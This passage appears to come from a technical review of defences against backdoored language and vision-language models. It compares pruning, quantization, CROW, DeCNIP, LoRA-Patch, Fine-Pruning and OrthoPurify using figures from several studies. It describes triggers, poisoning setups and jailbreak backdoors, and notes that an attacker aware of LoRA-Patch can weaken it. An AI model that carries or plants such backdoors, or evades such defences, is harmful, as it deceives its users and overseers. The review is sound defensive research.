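| Shakespearean style | 92 (86 to 97%) | 91 (85 to 96%) | −1.0 (−8.4 to +6.4) | 5.21, 5.03 |
| Question pattern | 77 (69 to 85%) | 70 (61 to 79%) | −7.1 (−19.2 to +5.1) | 5.04, 5.31 |

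Pruning stopped 9, 1 and 7 attacks, but all three intervals for the change include zero, so it may have had no effect.

That is slightly too harsh, because the intervals treat the two counts as independent samples, and the researchers presumably used the same 99 requests both times. Suppose nine requests with the nonsense string went from success to refusal and none went the other way. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 0.4% of the time. The same net drop would still be significant at the 5% level if up to four requests went from refusal to success. For the question pattern, the limit is one. Iwahana and colleagues report only totals, so the number of flips in each direction is unknown.

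All the results come from a single run, but the paper's appendix gives some idea of the noise. It lists the same undefended models in two other tables, with counts that differ by one or two requests. The question-pattern model has 75 successes there instead of 77, which would reduce the effect of pruning from seven requests to five. The style model has 91 in one of the tables, the same as its count after pruning.

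Another problem with the style row is that much of the 92.93% may have nothing to do with the adapter's backdoor. In a separate experiment, Iwahana and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests in the style of the Bible and tried them on nine models before training any of them on that style. Between 72% and 86% of the requests succeeded. The backdoors those models already had could explain some of this, but not much. On the Llama model with the question-pattern backdoor, the unfamiliar trigger word "BadMagic" worked 5% of the time and the Bible style 83%. Paraphrasing a request into archaic English seems to get past the model's refusals, or past the keyword search that detects refusals, even without a matching backdoor. If Shakespearean style has the same effect, pruning the adapter could not have removed that part of the score. Testing an ordinary Llama on the same paraphrased requests would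 settle the question, but they don't report a score for one.

The other two rows fit the norm calculation, which predicted that an adapter would lose little of its effect at 50% sparsity. Utility stayed roughly level, so a defender could have pruned much more before it visibly dropped. Iwahana and colleagues tested only 50% sparsity and mostly kept default settings, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect at 80% or 90%.

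The utility scores are also weak evidence that the adapters still work after pruning. MT-Bench consists of general questions, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can answer without an adapter, so an adapter ruined by pruning might score just as well as an intact one. Someone who downloaded an adapter for a particular skill would need to test that skill.

### What the other defences need to know

Iwahana and colleagues compared several existing defences, including pruning, with their own method, which did far better. In their method, the defender first adds a second backdoor to the suspect model, using a trigger the defender chooses, in this case "BadMagic". This is done by fine-tuning the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger and to refuse harmful requests that lack it. The defender then removes this dummy backdoor by training the model to refuse 200 requests that contain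 "BadMagic". The unknown backdoor largely disappears too, although no training example in either stage contains its trigger. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

The method relies on different triggers having similar effects inside the network. In models trained with two backdoors at once, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change each trigger made to each layer's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a word and a style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

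Both backdoors produce harmful answers, so their similarity could merely reflect similar outputs. To check this, the researchers also jailbroke the model without a backdoor, using an optimised suffix, and picked 16 requests on which all three methods gave closely matching answers. The two backdoors still resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix jailbreak. This supports the idea of a shared mechanism, though the sample is small.

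The comparison also includes BEEAR, fine-tuning, quantization and CROW. Fine-tuning trains the model on refusals of harmful requests, and quantization rounds the weights to 4-bit precision. CROW, from Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), is based on their observation that a model's internal representation of a text changes smoothly from layer to layer on clean inputs but abruptly when a trigger is present. It disturbs the input to make the changes between layers larger, then fine-tunes the model to keep them small while still predicting clean text.

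The table gives successful attacks out of 99, so lower is better.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Nonsense string | Style | Question pattern | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83 | 92 | 77 | 5.30, 5.21, 5.04 |
| Magnitude pruning | Nothing | 74 | 91 | 70 | 5.49, 5.03, 5.31 |
| Quantization | Nothing | 82 | 87 | 68 | 5.12, 4.91, 4.84 |
| CROW | Clean examples | 75 | 90 | 76 | 5.16, 5.31, 4.89 |
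| Fine-tuning | The attacker's aim, refusals | 57 | 87 | 24 | 5.40, 5.44, 5.32 |
| BEEAR | The attacker's aim, safe answers | 8 | 58 | 16 | 1.59, 4.74, 4.56 |
| Dummy backdoor | The attacker's aim, harmful answers and refusals | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.44, 5.42, 5.19 |

The defences that work use information about the attacker's goal. Pruning and quantization use no such information, and they stopped 17 and 15 of the 252 successful attacks, respectively. These totals are too close to suggest that zeroing the smallest weights disrupts a backdoor more than rounding all of them.

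Requiring the defender to know the backdoor's aim is demanding. Iwahana and colleagues tested a wrong guess by planting a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult the user, then checking whether removing it also removed a jailbreak backdoor. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 79.80% to 61.62% on Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% on Qwen, but rose slightly on Mistral, from 82.83% to 83.84%. A defender who has no idea what an adapter might be hiding can't count on the method. Magnitude pruning doesn't depend on the backdoor's aim, but it did little against any of the backdoors in this experiment.

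### Jailbreaks are a hard case

The code and test requests for that comparison come from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark covers data poisoning, direct edits to a model's weights, manipulation of its activations and attacks on its step-by-step reasoning, along with seven defences. Its pruning baseline is Wanda, which uses inputs measured on a sample of Wikipedia text, so its pruning results are not evidence for or against magnitude pruning. The benchmark does show that jailbreak backdoors are hard to remove by any method.

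On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Li and colleagues report an average ASR of 96.14% for five undefended jailbreak backdoors, but the undefended figures seem to be wrong. They match, to the second decimal, the figures in an earlier table of the same paper for a different attack, which makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. The average for jailbreaking in the earlier table is 84.24%. In the main table, the average ASR is between 83% and 86% after fine-tuning, quantization, Wanda, CROW or a change of sampling temperature. If 84.24% is the right baseline, these five defences had almost no effect, rather than a modest one. Only CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, made a clear difference, with an ASR of 42.22%.

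The same defences mostly did much better against backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests. CROW, for instance, cut the average ASR from 84.09% to 4.66%. Li and colleagues suggest that a refusal backdoor is easier to remove because it ties the trigger to one fixed answer, whereas a jailbreak backdoor must produce a different answer to every request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken the model's safety training, which would help the jailbreak.

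So the adapter test may have been unusually hard for magnitude pruning. It may also have been unfair to CROW, because Iwahana and colleagues ran CROW at a tenth of the learning rate that Min and colleagues used. Testing on other kinds of backdoor would tell us more about both defences.

### Pruning as a baseline for CROW

Min and colleagues appear to have tested magnitude pruning on backdoored language models. They describe one of their baselines as "magnitude-based pruning of model weights", which, taken literally, means magnitude pruning. There is a little doubt because they also say that it removes dormant neurons, and they cite a neuron-pruning defence by Wu and Wang alongside the compression paper by Han and colleagues.

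They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset, of which they poisoned 500. Some of the backdoors made the model write negative answers (sentiment steering) and others made it refuse harmless requests (targeted refusal). For each behaviour there were five versions, with triggers taken from the *BackdoorLLM* benchmark:

- BadNets inserts the word "BadMagic" at a random place.
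- VPI puts "Discussing OpenAI" at the start.
- Sleeper puts "Current year: 2024" at the start.
- MTBA uses one of these three triggers, chosen at random for each example.
- CTBA uses all three at once, in separate places.

Another backdoor made two CodeLlama models insert a line that prints "pwned" into the code they wrote. The table gives the average ASR over the five triggers, except for code injection, which had only one. It includes quantization for comparison because that is the other method that needs no data. For refusal on Llama-2-7B, the paper reports an average ASR of 92.09% without a defence, but the five individual results average 84.09%.

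| Model | Behaviour | No defence | Magnitude pruning | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Sentiment steering | 33.15% | 14.60% | 15.80% |
| Llama-2-7B | Targeted refusal | 84.09% | 63.42% | 39.52% |
| Llama-2-13B | Sentiment steering | 57.23% | 54.49% | 51.82% |
| Llama-2-13B | Targeted refusal | 90.12% | 66.59% | 65.51% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment steering | 53.33% | 17.90% | 56.02% |
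| Mistral-7B | Targeted refusal | 85.28% | 58.12% | 83.27% |
| CodeLlama-7B | Code injection | 63.41% | 33.02% | 33.33% |
| CodeLlama-13B | Code injection | 72.97% | 72.41% | 73.53% |

Magnitude pruning looks much better here than in the adapter test, since every average ASR fell, some by more than half. However, the effect varied widely between backdoors. Of the 32 backdoors, 25 worked more than half the time before any defence. Pruning cut the ASR by more than half for only five of those 25. For six of them the ASR rose, though mostly by amounts small enough to be noise.

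The VPI trigger shows how erratic the results are. On Llama-2-13B, pruning cut its refusal backdoor from 90.89% to 1.02%, but the sentiment backdoor with the same trigger rose from 81.68% to 89.45%. Even the success with refusal is weak evidence about small weights. Any disturbance to the model seems to have broken that backdoor, since clean fine-tuning left it at 1.10% and quantization at 0.00%.

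Pruning appeared to do best on CodeLlama-7B, where it cut the ASR by almost half and barely changed the utility score, from 3.00 to 2.99. But quantization gave practically the same result, with an ASR of 33.33% and a utility score of 2.98. On the larger CodeLlama, neither method had much effect.

Pruning clearly beat quantization only on Mistral, where it also sharply reduced utility. The five refusal models scored between 5.01 and 5.35 for utility before pruning and between 2.66 and 2.98 afterwards, while quantization left them at about 5. A loss that large suggests that Min and colleagues pruned the base weights along with the adapter, since even destroying the adapter would only have restored the original Mistral.

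General damage to the model can't fully explain why pruning removed some of Mistral's backdoors. After pruning, the refusal model with the BadNets trigger had a utility score of 2.98 and an ASR of 92.46%, slightly higher than before. The refusal model with the VPI trigger had a utility score of 2.68, and its ASR fell from 92.39% to 4.55%. Pruning damaged the two models about equally, so it evidently destroyed something that the VPI backdoor needed and the BadNets backdoor didn't, much as in the example of four weights and two triggers. This doesn't help a defender much, because they would have to try the trigger to find out which backdoor had survived.

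CROW did much better in the same experiment. Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples took under four minutes per model and reduced the average ASR to at most 7% for every combination of model and behaviour in the table. Its utility scores on Mistral's refusal models stayed between 4.18 and 4.80. The clean examples are ordinary instructions and answers, which are freely available.

### Five ways of pruning a whole model

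Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test as part of their benchmark in *ToxScreen*. They trained roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their work is mostly about finding triggers, but they also used pruning to test whether a backdoor sits in a small part of the network. They expected general abilities to be spread widely, because pretraining builds them from a huge variety of text, and a backdoor to be more localised, because it comes from a narrow set of examples. If so, pruning the appropriate parts should remove the backdoor before it removes general abilities.

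They compared five strategies at sparsities of 0, 10, 50 and 90%: removing attention heads, removing MLP layers (the feed-forward blocks), magnitude pruning with a global ranking, magnitude pruning with a ranking inside each layer, and deleting weights at random. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, on which a model that guesses scores about 0.25.

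Hughes and colleagues note that removing heads or MLP layers left the models with about 75% of their original MMLU score. But random guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, so the last column below shows how much of the score above guessing remained, with 0.58 as the score before pruning. All rows are for 50% sparsity.

| Backdoor | What they pruned | ASR before and after | Share of ASR left | MMLU after | Share of above-chance MMLU left |
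|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Attention heads | 21%, 10% | 48% | 0.43 to 0.45 | 55 to 61% |
| Refusal suppression | MLP layers | 21%, 7% | 33% | 0.43 to 0.45 | 55 to 61% |
| Refusal suppression | Individual weights | 21%, 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Sentiment steering | Heads or MLP layers | 46%, 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |

Pruning individual weights cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the refusal backdoors, which are jailbreaks like those in the adapter test, to 2%. It also eliminated most of what the models knew, and a model with an MMLU score of 0.30 is too weak to be useful. The 2% is even less impressive because the classifier that scores the attacks counts a success only when the answer actually carries out the harmful request, so a model that can no longer write a coherent answer automatically gets a low ASR. The keyword search in the adapter test has the opposite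 bias and would tend to overstate the ASR of such a model.

Hughes and colleagues take the results for heads and MLP layers as support for their hypothesis, but correcting for guessing weakens that support. Removing heads reduced the backdoor's ASR by about half and the model's above-chance score by about two-fifths, so it barely separated the backdoor from the model's normal performance. Removing MLP layers separated them somewhat better. Hughes and colleagues don't explain how they chose which components to remove in either case, so it isn't clear that magnitude played any role.

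The starting ASR of 21% is an average over every model with this kind of backdoor, and many of the backdoors never worked well. Even among the strongest refusal backdoors for each base model, ASR ranged from 22% to 82%. Some of these models also complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent, up to 45% of the time for Gemma-3-12B. Part of the 21% is therefore ordinary compliance, and the drop to 2% is partly a drop in that compliance.

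Hughes and colleagues give only one combined result for global magnitude pruning, layer-wise magnitude pruning and random deletion, which is the main gap in their evidence on magnitude pruning. If the figures are simple averages of the three, and random deletion of half the weights left the models guessing, as it probably did, the two magnitude strategies averaged about 0.325 on MMLU, which is still very poor, and an ASR of no more than 3%. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity therefore probably suppressed these backdoors, but it probably also ruined the models.

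Separate figures could have shown whether choosing small weights made any difference. The sweep included random deletion at 10% sparsity and magnitude pruning at 50%, which by the earlier calculation remove similar amounts of the squared norm. If the ASR fell much further under magnitude pruning, that would be evidence that small weights carry the backdoor. The results for 10% sparsity are missing, although a pruned model would be most likely to remain usable at that level.

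The pruning results also combine models that Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned in full with models they fine-tuned using LoRA, including all the 70B models. It's therefore unclear whether a backdoor from a low-rank update survives pruning better or worse than one spread over all the weights.

The hypothesis failed outright for sentiment steering. At 50% sparsity, the ASR and the above-chance part of the MMLU score fell by the same proportion. At 90%, MMLU fell to 0.24, which is about chance level, while the ASR rose from an initial 46% to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persists and in some cases grows stronger as the model degrades.

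That conclusion seems doubtful. The benchmark uses another language model to classify, yes or no, whether an answer expresses strong negative sentiment. A model at 90% sparsity may well produce nonsense, and there is no particular reason to trust the classification of nonsense. If the pruned models scored just as high without the trigger, the rise would have nothing to do with the backdoor. Checking this would require the ASR on untriggered inputs at the same sparsity, which the published results don't include.

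## Comparisons with pruning guided by data

Magnitude pruning is based only on the size of each weight, not on the inputs the weight multiplies, so it can't account for how a trigger changes those inputs. A defender with some data can use measured activations or gradients to decide what to prune. If that worked reliably, the problem with magnitude pruning would be its use of weight size as a score, and pruning itself would still be a sound defence.

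Four studies test the idea. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* and Huo and colleagues cover jailbreak backdoors in chat models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* covers models that describe images and answer questions about them. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model. None of them tests magnitude pruning, so their results apply to it only to the extent that it resembles the pruning rules they tested.

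### What the rules measure and how the studies applied them

| Rule | What it measures | Data it needs | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Weight size times the norm of the input | Ordinary text | Small weights on weak inputs |
| Low activation (Fine-Pruning) | Average activation of each neuron | Clean inputs | The quietest neurons |
| Gradient-based pruning | How strongly the loss responds to an attention head's weights | Clean inputs with answers | The heads with the weakest response |
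| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | How much harm a small disturbance to a neuron does | Clean inputs with answers | The most sensitive neurons |
| Critical neuron isolation (DeCNIP) | How much a trigger-like string changes a neuron's activation | Harmful and harmless prompts | Most of the strength of the neurons that change most |
| CLP | The size of a channel's weights | None | The largest channels |

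Wanda is the method most similar to magnitude pruning. If all the inputs to a layer had the same norm, the two methods would rank the weights feeding any one output in the same order.

Gradient-based pruning and ANP use similar information but select parts of the model for opposite reasons. Gradient-based pruning removes the parts that matter least to the loss on clean data, on the old premise that a backdoor occupies spare capacity. ANP (Wu and Wang, 2021) looks for neurons that are unusually sensitive. The defender attaches an adjustable multiplier, or mask, to each neuron and searches for the small disturbances that do the most harm on clean data. The defender then trains the masks to limit that harm and deletes the neurons whose masks end up below a threshold.

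The studies also differ in how they applied the rules:

| Test | Part pruned | Amount | Clean data | Fine-tuning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda on five chat models | Full model | Not given | For scoring | None mentioned |
| Wanda on models with LoRA adapters | Base and adapter together | 30%, fixed | For scoring | None |
| Low activation on vision-language models | Adapter | 10 to 95%, tuned to each model | 1,000 examples | Two epochs |
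| ANP on vision-language models | Adapter | Fixed threshold | 500 examples (128 for Qwen) | None mentioned |
| CLP on vision-language models | Adapter | Fixed threshold | None | None |
| Gradient-based pruning on BERT | Attention heads | Until accuracy falls below 85% | 60,570 training examples | Three epochs |

Testing pruning rules at a fixed sparsity can make a rule look better or worse than it is, because a sparsity that is harmless in one model may badly damage another. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor on its own, so only the additional weakening can be attributed to pruning.

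### Wanda on whole models

The DeCNIP study used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four jailbreak attacks. VPI and SleeperAgent plant the backdoor through training, while BadEdit and JailbreakEdit write it directly into the weights. The worst result in the column headed "Pruning" is for one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose HumanEval score fell from 47.68% to 0.24%, or less than one solved problem out of 164.

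The researchers cite the Wanda paper for this column in their list of baselines, so the rule was very probably Wanda. This isn't certain, because Iwahana and colleagues cite the same paper for what was actually magnitude pruning. The researchers don't give the sparsity. They also label the row "Badnet", which isn't one of their four attacks. The label presumably refers to BadEdit, for which they used the BadNets trigger word, "BadMagic".

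The table averages the four attacks. For DeCNIP it gives the ASR with the attacker's original trigger.

| Model | ASR: no defence | Wanda | Gradient-based | DeCNIP | HumanEval: no defence | Wanda | Gradient-based | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 20.93% | 27.95% | 10.45% | 11.28% | 4.05% | 0.46% | 10.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 37.02% | 50.11% | 0.18% | 48.99% | 2.23% | 12.40% | 47.58% |
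| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 25.56% | 13.37% | 0.27% | 45.92% | 43.63% | 22.88% | 43.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 32.50% | 31.04% | 1.46% | 74.76% | 45.03% | 16.71% | 73.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 33.27% | 32.99% | 0.24% | 80.80% | 39.18% | 25.38% | 79.16% |

On four of the models Wanda cut the ASR by about half or more, but it also cut the HumanEval score by about 40% or more. On Gemma neither number moved much. The individual Gemma results are more telling than the average. For three of the attacks, pruning left the model about as capable as before, and the ASR changed by less than four percentage points, twice upwards. For JailbreakEdit the ASR fell from 21.39% to 0.56%, and the model's score on general instructions fell from 74.80% to 1.70%. (Its MT-Bench score fell only from 7.70 to 6.95, so one of those two utility scores must be misleading.)

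We would expect this if Wanda lowers the ASR mainly by damaging the model. The scoring strengthens the effect because, as in the tests by Hughes and colleagues, an attack counts as successful only if the answer follows the harmful instruction. A model too damaged to follow the instruction therefore appears safe.

The damage to Llama-3.1 was uneven, though. Its average MT-Bench score fell only from 7.89 to 7.04, while its HumanEval programming score fell to 0.24%. HumanEval counts only programs that run correctly, so one persistent fault, perhaps in formatting, could make nearly every answer fail. The 0.24% score therefore doesn't show that pruning destroyed 99% of the model's ability.

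Huo and colleagues tested Wanda at a much lower sparsity, 30%. They trained rank-32 adapters for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, with 5% of the examples poisoned using the same five trigger schemes as Min and colleagues. They then pruned each combined model.

Pruning had little effect. The reported percentages correspond to 1,132 successful attacks out of 1,485 before pruning and 1,143 afterwards. All five backdoors in Llama-3-8B worked slightly more often after pruning. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by less than two points on every model.

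The earlier calculation for merged models predicts something like this. At 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning would remove about 30% of the update's squared norm, almost at random, but only about 1.5% of the base matrix's. The update would still respond to a trigger at roughly 70% of its original strength. The same holds for Wanda if the input norms are unrelated to the update. Magnitude pruning would therefore probably have failed here too.

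Since 30% sparsity barely affected Llama-3.1's arithmetic, the DeCNIP experiments probably used a much higher sparsity. Neither study looked for a sparsity in between that removes the backdoor and keeps the skill.

### Steering the adapter instead of pruning it

Huo and colleagues proposed their own defence, LoRA-Patch, which deletes no weights. It relies on the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. They found that training an adapter on clean data shifted this direction moderately, and that training on data containing a backdoor shifted it considerably more.

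The defender measures the refusal direction in each of the last eight layers, once in the trusted base model and once with the suspect adapter attached. Call the two directions b and c, both scaled to length 1. The part of c that b doesn't account for is

o = c − (c·b)b.

While the model is answering, the patch adds 1.1 times b and 0.6 times o (also scaled to length 1) to the activations in each of those layers. This pushes the model back towards refusing as the base model would, without changing any weights. Building the patch took 15 seconds on Llama-3-8B.

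The average ASR without a defence was 76.77% on Llama-3-8B, 73.74% on Llama-3.1-8B and 78.18% on Mistral. LoRA-Patch reduced it to 38.97%, 40.20% and 50.11%, and lowered GSM8K accuracy by about one to two points. It reduced the ASR much more than Wanda, CROW or clean fine-tuning did in the same tests, though about half of the attacks still succeeded. With adapters trained on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, LoRA-Patch reduced the ASR on Mistral only from 78.59% to 71.12%.

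An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. When Huo and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty for moving the refusal direction, LoRA-Patch removed about 22% of the ASR on average, compared with 56% without the penalty. The method also assumes that the backdoor involves refusal, so there's no obvious reason for it to work on an adapter that secretly promotes a brand.

One of their side experiments shows that an ASR means little for a broken model. When they steered the first eight layers, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero and the ASR rose to 100%. When they steered the next eight, accuracy again fell to zero, but so did the ASR.

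### DeCNIP step by step

DeCNIP is based on the observation that a trigger makes a model's activations on a harmful request resemble those on a harmless one. In the later layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations on harmful requests with a trigger were closer to those on ordinary questions than to those on harmful requests without one. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so the method first searches for a string that has the same effect.

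1. Put a meaningless three-token string, "!!!", in front of 50 harmful requests.
2. Measure how far the model's outputs on these requests differ from its outputs on harmless prompts. Use the gradient to list replacement tokens that should reduce the difference.
3. Try a batch of random single-token replacements from the list, keep the best string and repeat. Save any string that draws out harmful answers often enough.
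4. Record each neuron's average activation in the feed-forward blocks, first on normal prompts (harmful and harmless, weighted equally) and then on harmful prompts with the saved strings.
5. Mark a neuron if the strings raise its already positive activation by more than an amount η and by more than a proportion λ. In the parts of the block with no activation function, also mark it if its activation changes sign and moves by more than η.
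6. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a factor α, which is 0.1 by default.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the thresholds were η = 1.5 for the absolute rise in a neuron's activation and λ = 0.25 for the relative rise. Neither test uses the size of the neuron's weights. A neuron that goes from 4 to 6 passes both tests. A neuron that goes from 10 to 12 fails the second because the rise is only 20%. A neuron that goes from 0.2 to 1.0 becomes five times as active but fails the first, because 0.8 is below η.

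The method marked about 0.1% of the neurons. With the original triggers, the average ASR fell below 1.5% on four of the five models and to 10.45% on Llama-2, and HumanEval scores fell by less than three points. The search found mostly fragments of code and other gibberish that did not resemble the attackers' triggers, but weakening the neurons that respond to these strings also disabled the real triggers. This fits the similarity between triggers that Iwahana and colleagues measured.

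So a score built on the right data does much better than Wanda, but DeCNIP had several advantages in the test that Wanda lacked. The search looks for compliance with harmful requests, so the defender must already have guessed that the backdoor is a jailbreak. A string qualifies in step 3 if its success rate exceeds 90% of the original trigger's, a rate that a defender without the trigger couldn't know. The harmful requests come from JailbreakBench, and the researchers used the same benchmark to plant at least two of the four backdoors. They also set η and λ separately for each model.

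The most instructive test varied α, the factor by which the marked neurons' weights are multiplied. On Llama-3.1-8B with the VPI backdoor, an α of 0.1 left an ASR of 0.97% and a HumanEval score of 47.92%. Setting the weights to zero, as pruning normally does, left an ASR of 0.14% and a HumanEval score of 0.49%. The same change lowered Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 79.34% to 0.85%. Deleting a thousandth of the neurons thus damaged programming ability as badly as Wanda had on Llama-3.1. Ordinary work depends on these neurons, so a defender who finds them still can't safely delete them.

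The drop is also strangely abrupt. Cutting the weights to a tenth (α = 0.1) lowered Llama-3.1's HumanEval score by about one point, while cutting them to a hundredth lowered it to 4.51%, although the second step removes far less weight than the first. The researchers describe the collapse as over-pruning, but that doesn't explain why it is so sudden. Until someone explains it, it seems worth checking α = 0.1 on every new model.

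### What pruning adds to fine-tuning

Chapagain and colleagues combined pruning with fine-tuning, as the 2018 Fine-Pruning method did. Their BERT model classified sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and text in the style of the Bible or poetry triggered the other. Both backdoors made the model classify negative sentences as positive.

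The gradient-based pruning method first fine-tuned the suspect model on clean data. It then scored each attention head by the norm of the loss gradient with respect to one of the head's weight matrices, summed over batches of clean data. It removed the lowest-scoring heads a few at a time until accuracy fell below 85%, then restored heads removed in the last step. Finally, it applied the resulting mask to the original suspect model and fine-tuned that model.

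The table gives the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences that the model classifies as positive, which is used here as the attack success rate (ASR). Accuracy on clean sentences was between 91% and 93% in every row.

| Method | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.73% ± 3.97 | 35.37% ± 2.05 |
| Fine-tuning only, higher learning rate | 33.35% ± 3.86 | 28.22% ± 3.82 |
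| Gradient-based pruning | 31.71% ± 0.85 | 30.29% ± 1.36 |
| Gradient-based pruning, with a penalty on large weights | 33.62% ± 1.90 | 31.56% ± 2.85 |
| Pruning heads with low variance, more in later layers | 37.35% ± 0.78 | 33.01% ± 2.39 |
| Pruning random heads and combining several models | 37.54% ± 2.50 | 32.31% ± 4.34 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.54% ± 1.99 | 28.11% ± 1.52 |
| Pruning heads with low uncertainty (Bayesian) | 37.37% ± 1.37 | 29.52% ± 1.25 |

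On the sentence-structure trigger, gradient-based pruning beat plain fine-tuning by ten points, but raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ without pruning gained more than eight of those points. The remaining difference is well within the reported spread. On the style trigger, the higher learning rate beat gradient-based pruning and practically tied with the best of the six pruning methods.

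Pruning heads at random is a useful control that most such studies lack. On the sentence-structure trigger, ranking heads by variance or uncertainty did no better than random pruning. Ranking them by gradients did about six points better, so the gradient score carried some information.

It is also unclear what would count as a good result, because Chapagain and colleagues don't report how often a clean BERT flips the same rewritten sentences. A clean model would get some wrong anyway, and rewriting a review can blur its meaning, so part of the 31.71% may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The defender also needs 60,570 clean labelled sentences, and anyone with that much data and a trusted copy of BERT could train a new classifier instead.

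Gradient-based pruning did badly on chat models in the DeCNIP experiments, as the earlier table shows. However, the researchers had to rebuild the method's training data from JailbreakBench, and a method designed for choosing between two labels may not work well after that change. The result is therefore weak evidence about gradient-based pruning and no evidence about magnitude pruning.

The vision-language study shows more clearly what pruning adds. It used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in which a small adapter converts image features into input for a language model. This adapter is a separate set of layers, not a LoRA adapter. The researchers fine-tuned the adapter on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned, so that a trigger in the image made the model write "you have been hacked lol". Using a fixed phrase makes the attacks easy to score and ensures that gibberish isn't counted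 as a success. The six attacks included a patch of noise (BadNet), a faint picture laid over the whole image (Blended) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet).

For Fine-Pruning, they ranked neurons by average activation on clean data and removed as many as they could without reducing utility by more than 2.5%. They then fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. This is the fairest treatment of pruning in the four studies, because they pruned each model as far as the utility limit allowed. The figures below are averages over the six attacks, with utility in brackets. Utility is similarity to human captions (CIDEr) for the caption tasks and answer accuracy in per cent for the question tasks.

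| Defence | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% (121) | 98% (72) | 99% (63) | 99% (84) |
| Fine-tuning only | 83% (132) | 96% (67) | 51% (63) | 17% (49) |
| Fine-Pruning | 27% (126) | 47% (67) | 44% (63) | 52% (86) |
| ANP | 53% (124) | 53% (37) | 99% (57) | 99% (85) |
| CLP | 32% (117) | 50% (65) | 98% (52) | 98% (84) |
| OrthoPurify (the study's own method) | 0% (127) | 0% (71) | 0% (63) | 0% (84) |

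Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning used the same examples and training settings, so any difference in their results comes from pruning. On LLaVA, Fine-Pruning gave a lower ASR than fine-tuning alone in all twelve tests, often by a lot. On Qwen, it gave a lower ASR in five of twelve tests and did worse in six. But in four of those six, fine-tuning alone had badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions.

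Removing neurons with low activations can therefore help a great deal, which supports the premise that these adapters have idle capacity, but it isn't dependable. Across all 24 tests, Fine-Pruning brought the ASR below 10% eight times and left it above 50% twelve times. For LLaVA's captions, the ASR after Fine-Pruning was 0.59% with the noise patch and 86.91% with the faint overlay.

ANP did worse, although the researchers had to adapt it from image classifiers and used a fixed disturbance size. On Qwen's captions, the ASR for every attack was the same to two decimal places with ANP as with no defence. Either the method doesn't suit this model or the settings were wrong for it. When ANP lowered the ASR on LLaVA's question answering, it often made the model much less accurate. In one case the ASR fell to 0.20%, but accuracy fell from 66.41% to 17.97%.

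### Large weights as a sign of tampering

CLP removes unusually large channels, on the reasoning that a backdoor has to turn a small trigger into a large change in the output. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* set the cut-off at one standard deviation above the layer's average row norm.

On LLaVA, this method worked surprisingly well for one that uses no data. It cut the ASR for the noise patch on question answering from 92.29% to 4.10%, while accuracy fell from 76.92% to 71.16%. It did this by deleting weights that magnitude pruning would mostly have kept. On Qwen, it had almost no effect.

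Even on LLaVA, it's hard to say whether a large row norm was a sign of tampering. If row norms are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of the rows in any layer lie more than one standard deviation above the average, so the rule will delete rows whether or not the layer contains a backdoor. Removing the same number of rows at random, or the same number of the smallest rows, would have shown whether it mattered that the deleted rows were large. Removing the smallest rows would also have tested structured magnitude pruning.

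In 2024, Nan Li and colleagues published a related defence for image models that looks for neurons whose size is out of proportion to their importance. It would flag the silent neuron with weights of 2 and −2, which magnitude pruning would keep. However, it needs data to measure importance, whereas the main attraction of magnitude pruning is that it needs none.

OrthoPurify, the vision-language study's own method, selects what to remove by the directions of the update rather than the size of individual weights. The defender briefly fine-tunes the original adapter on 64 clean examples to estimate the update that clean training would produce. The method then compares the ten strongest input directions of this reference update with those of the suspect update, and subtracts from the suspect update any direction more than 50° from the reference. The ASR fell to 0% in all 24 tests. In a further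 test with a LoRA version of LLaVA, it fell from 100% to 0% for the noise patch and to 1.56% for TrojVLM, an attack that inserts the phrase into an otherwise normal caption.

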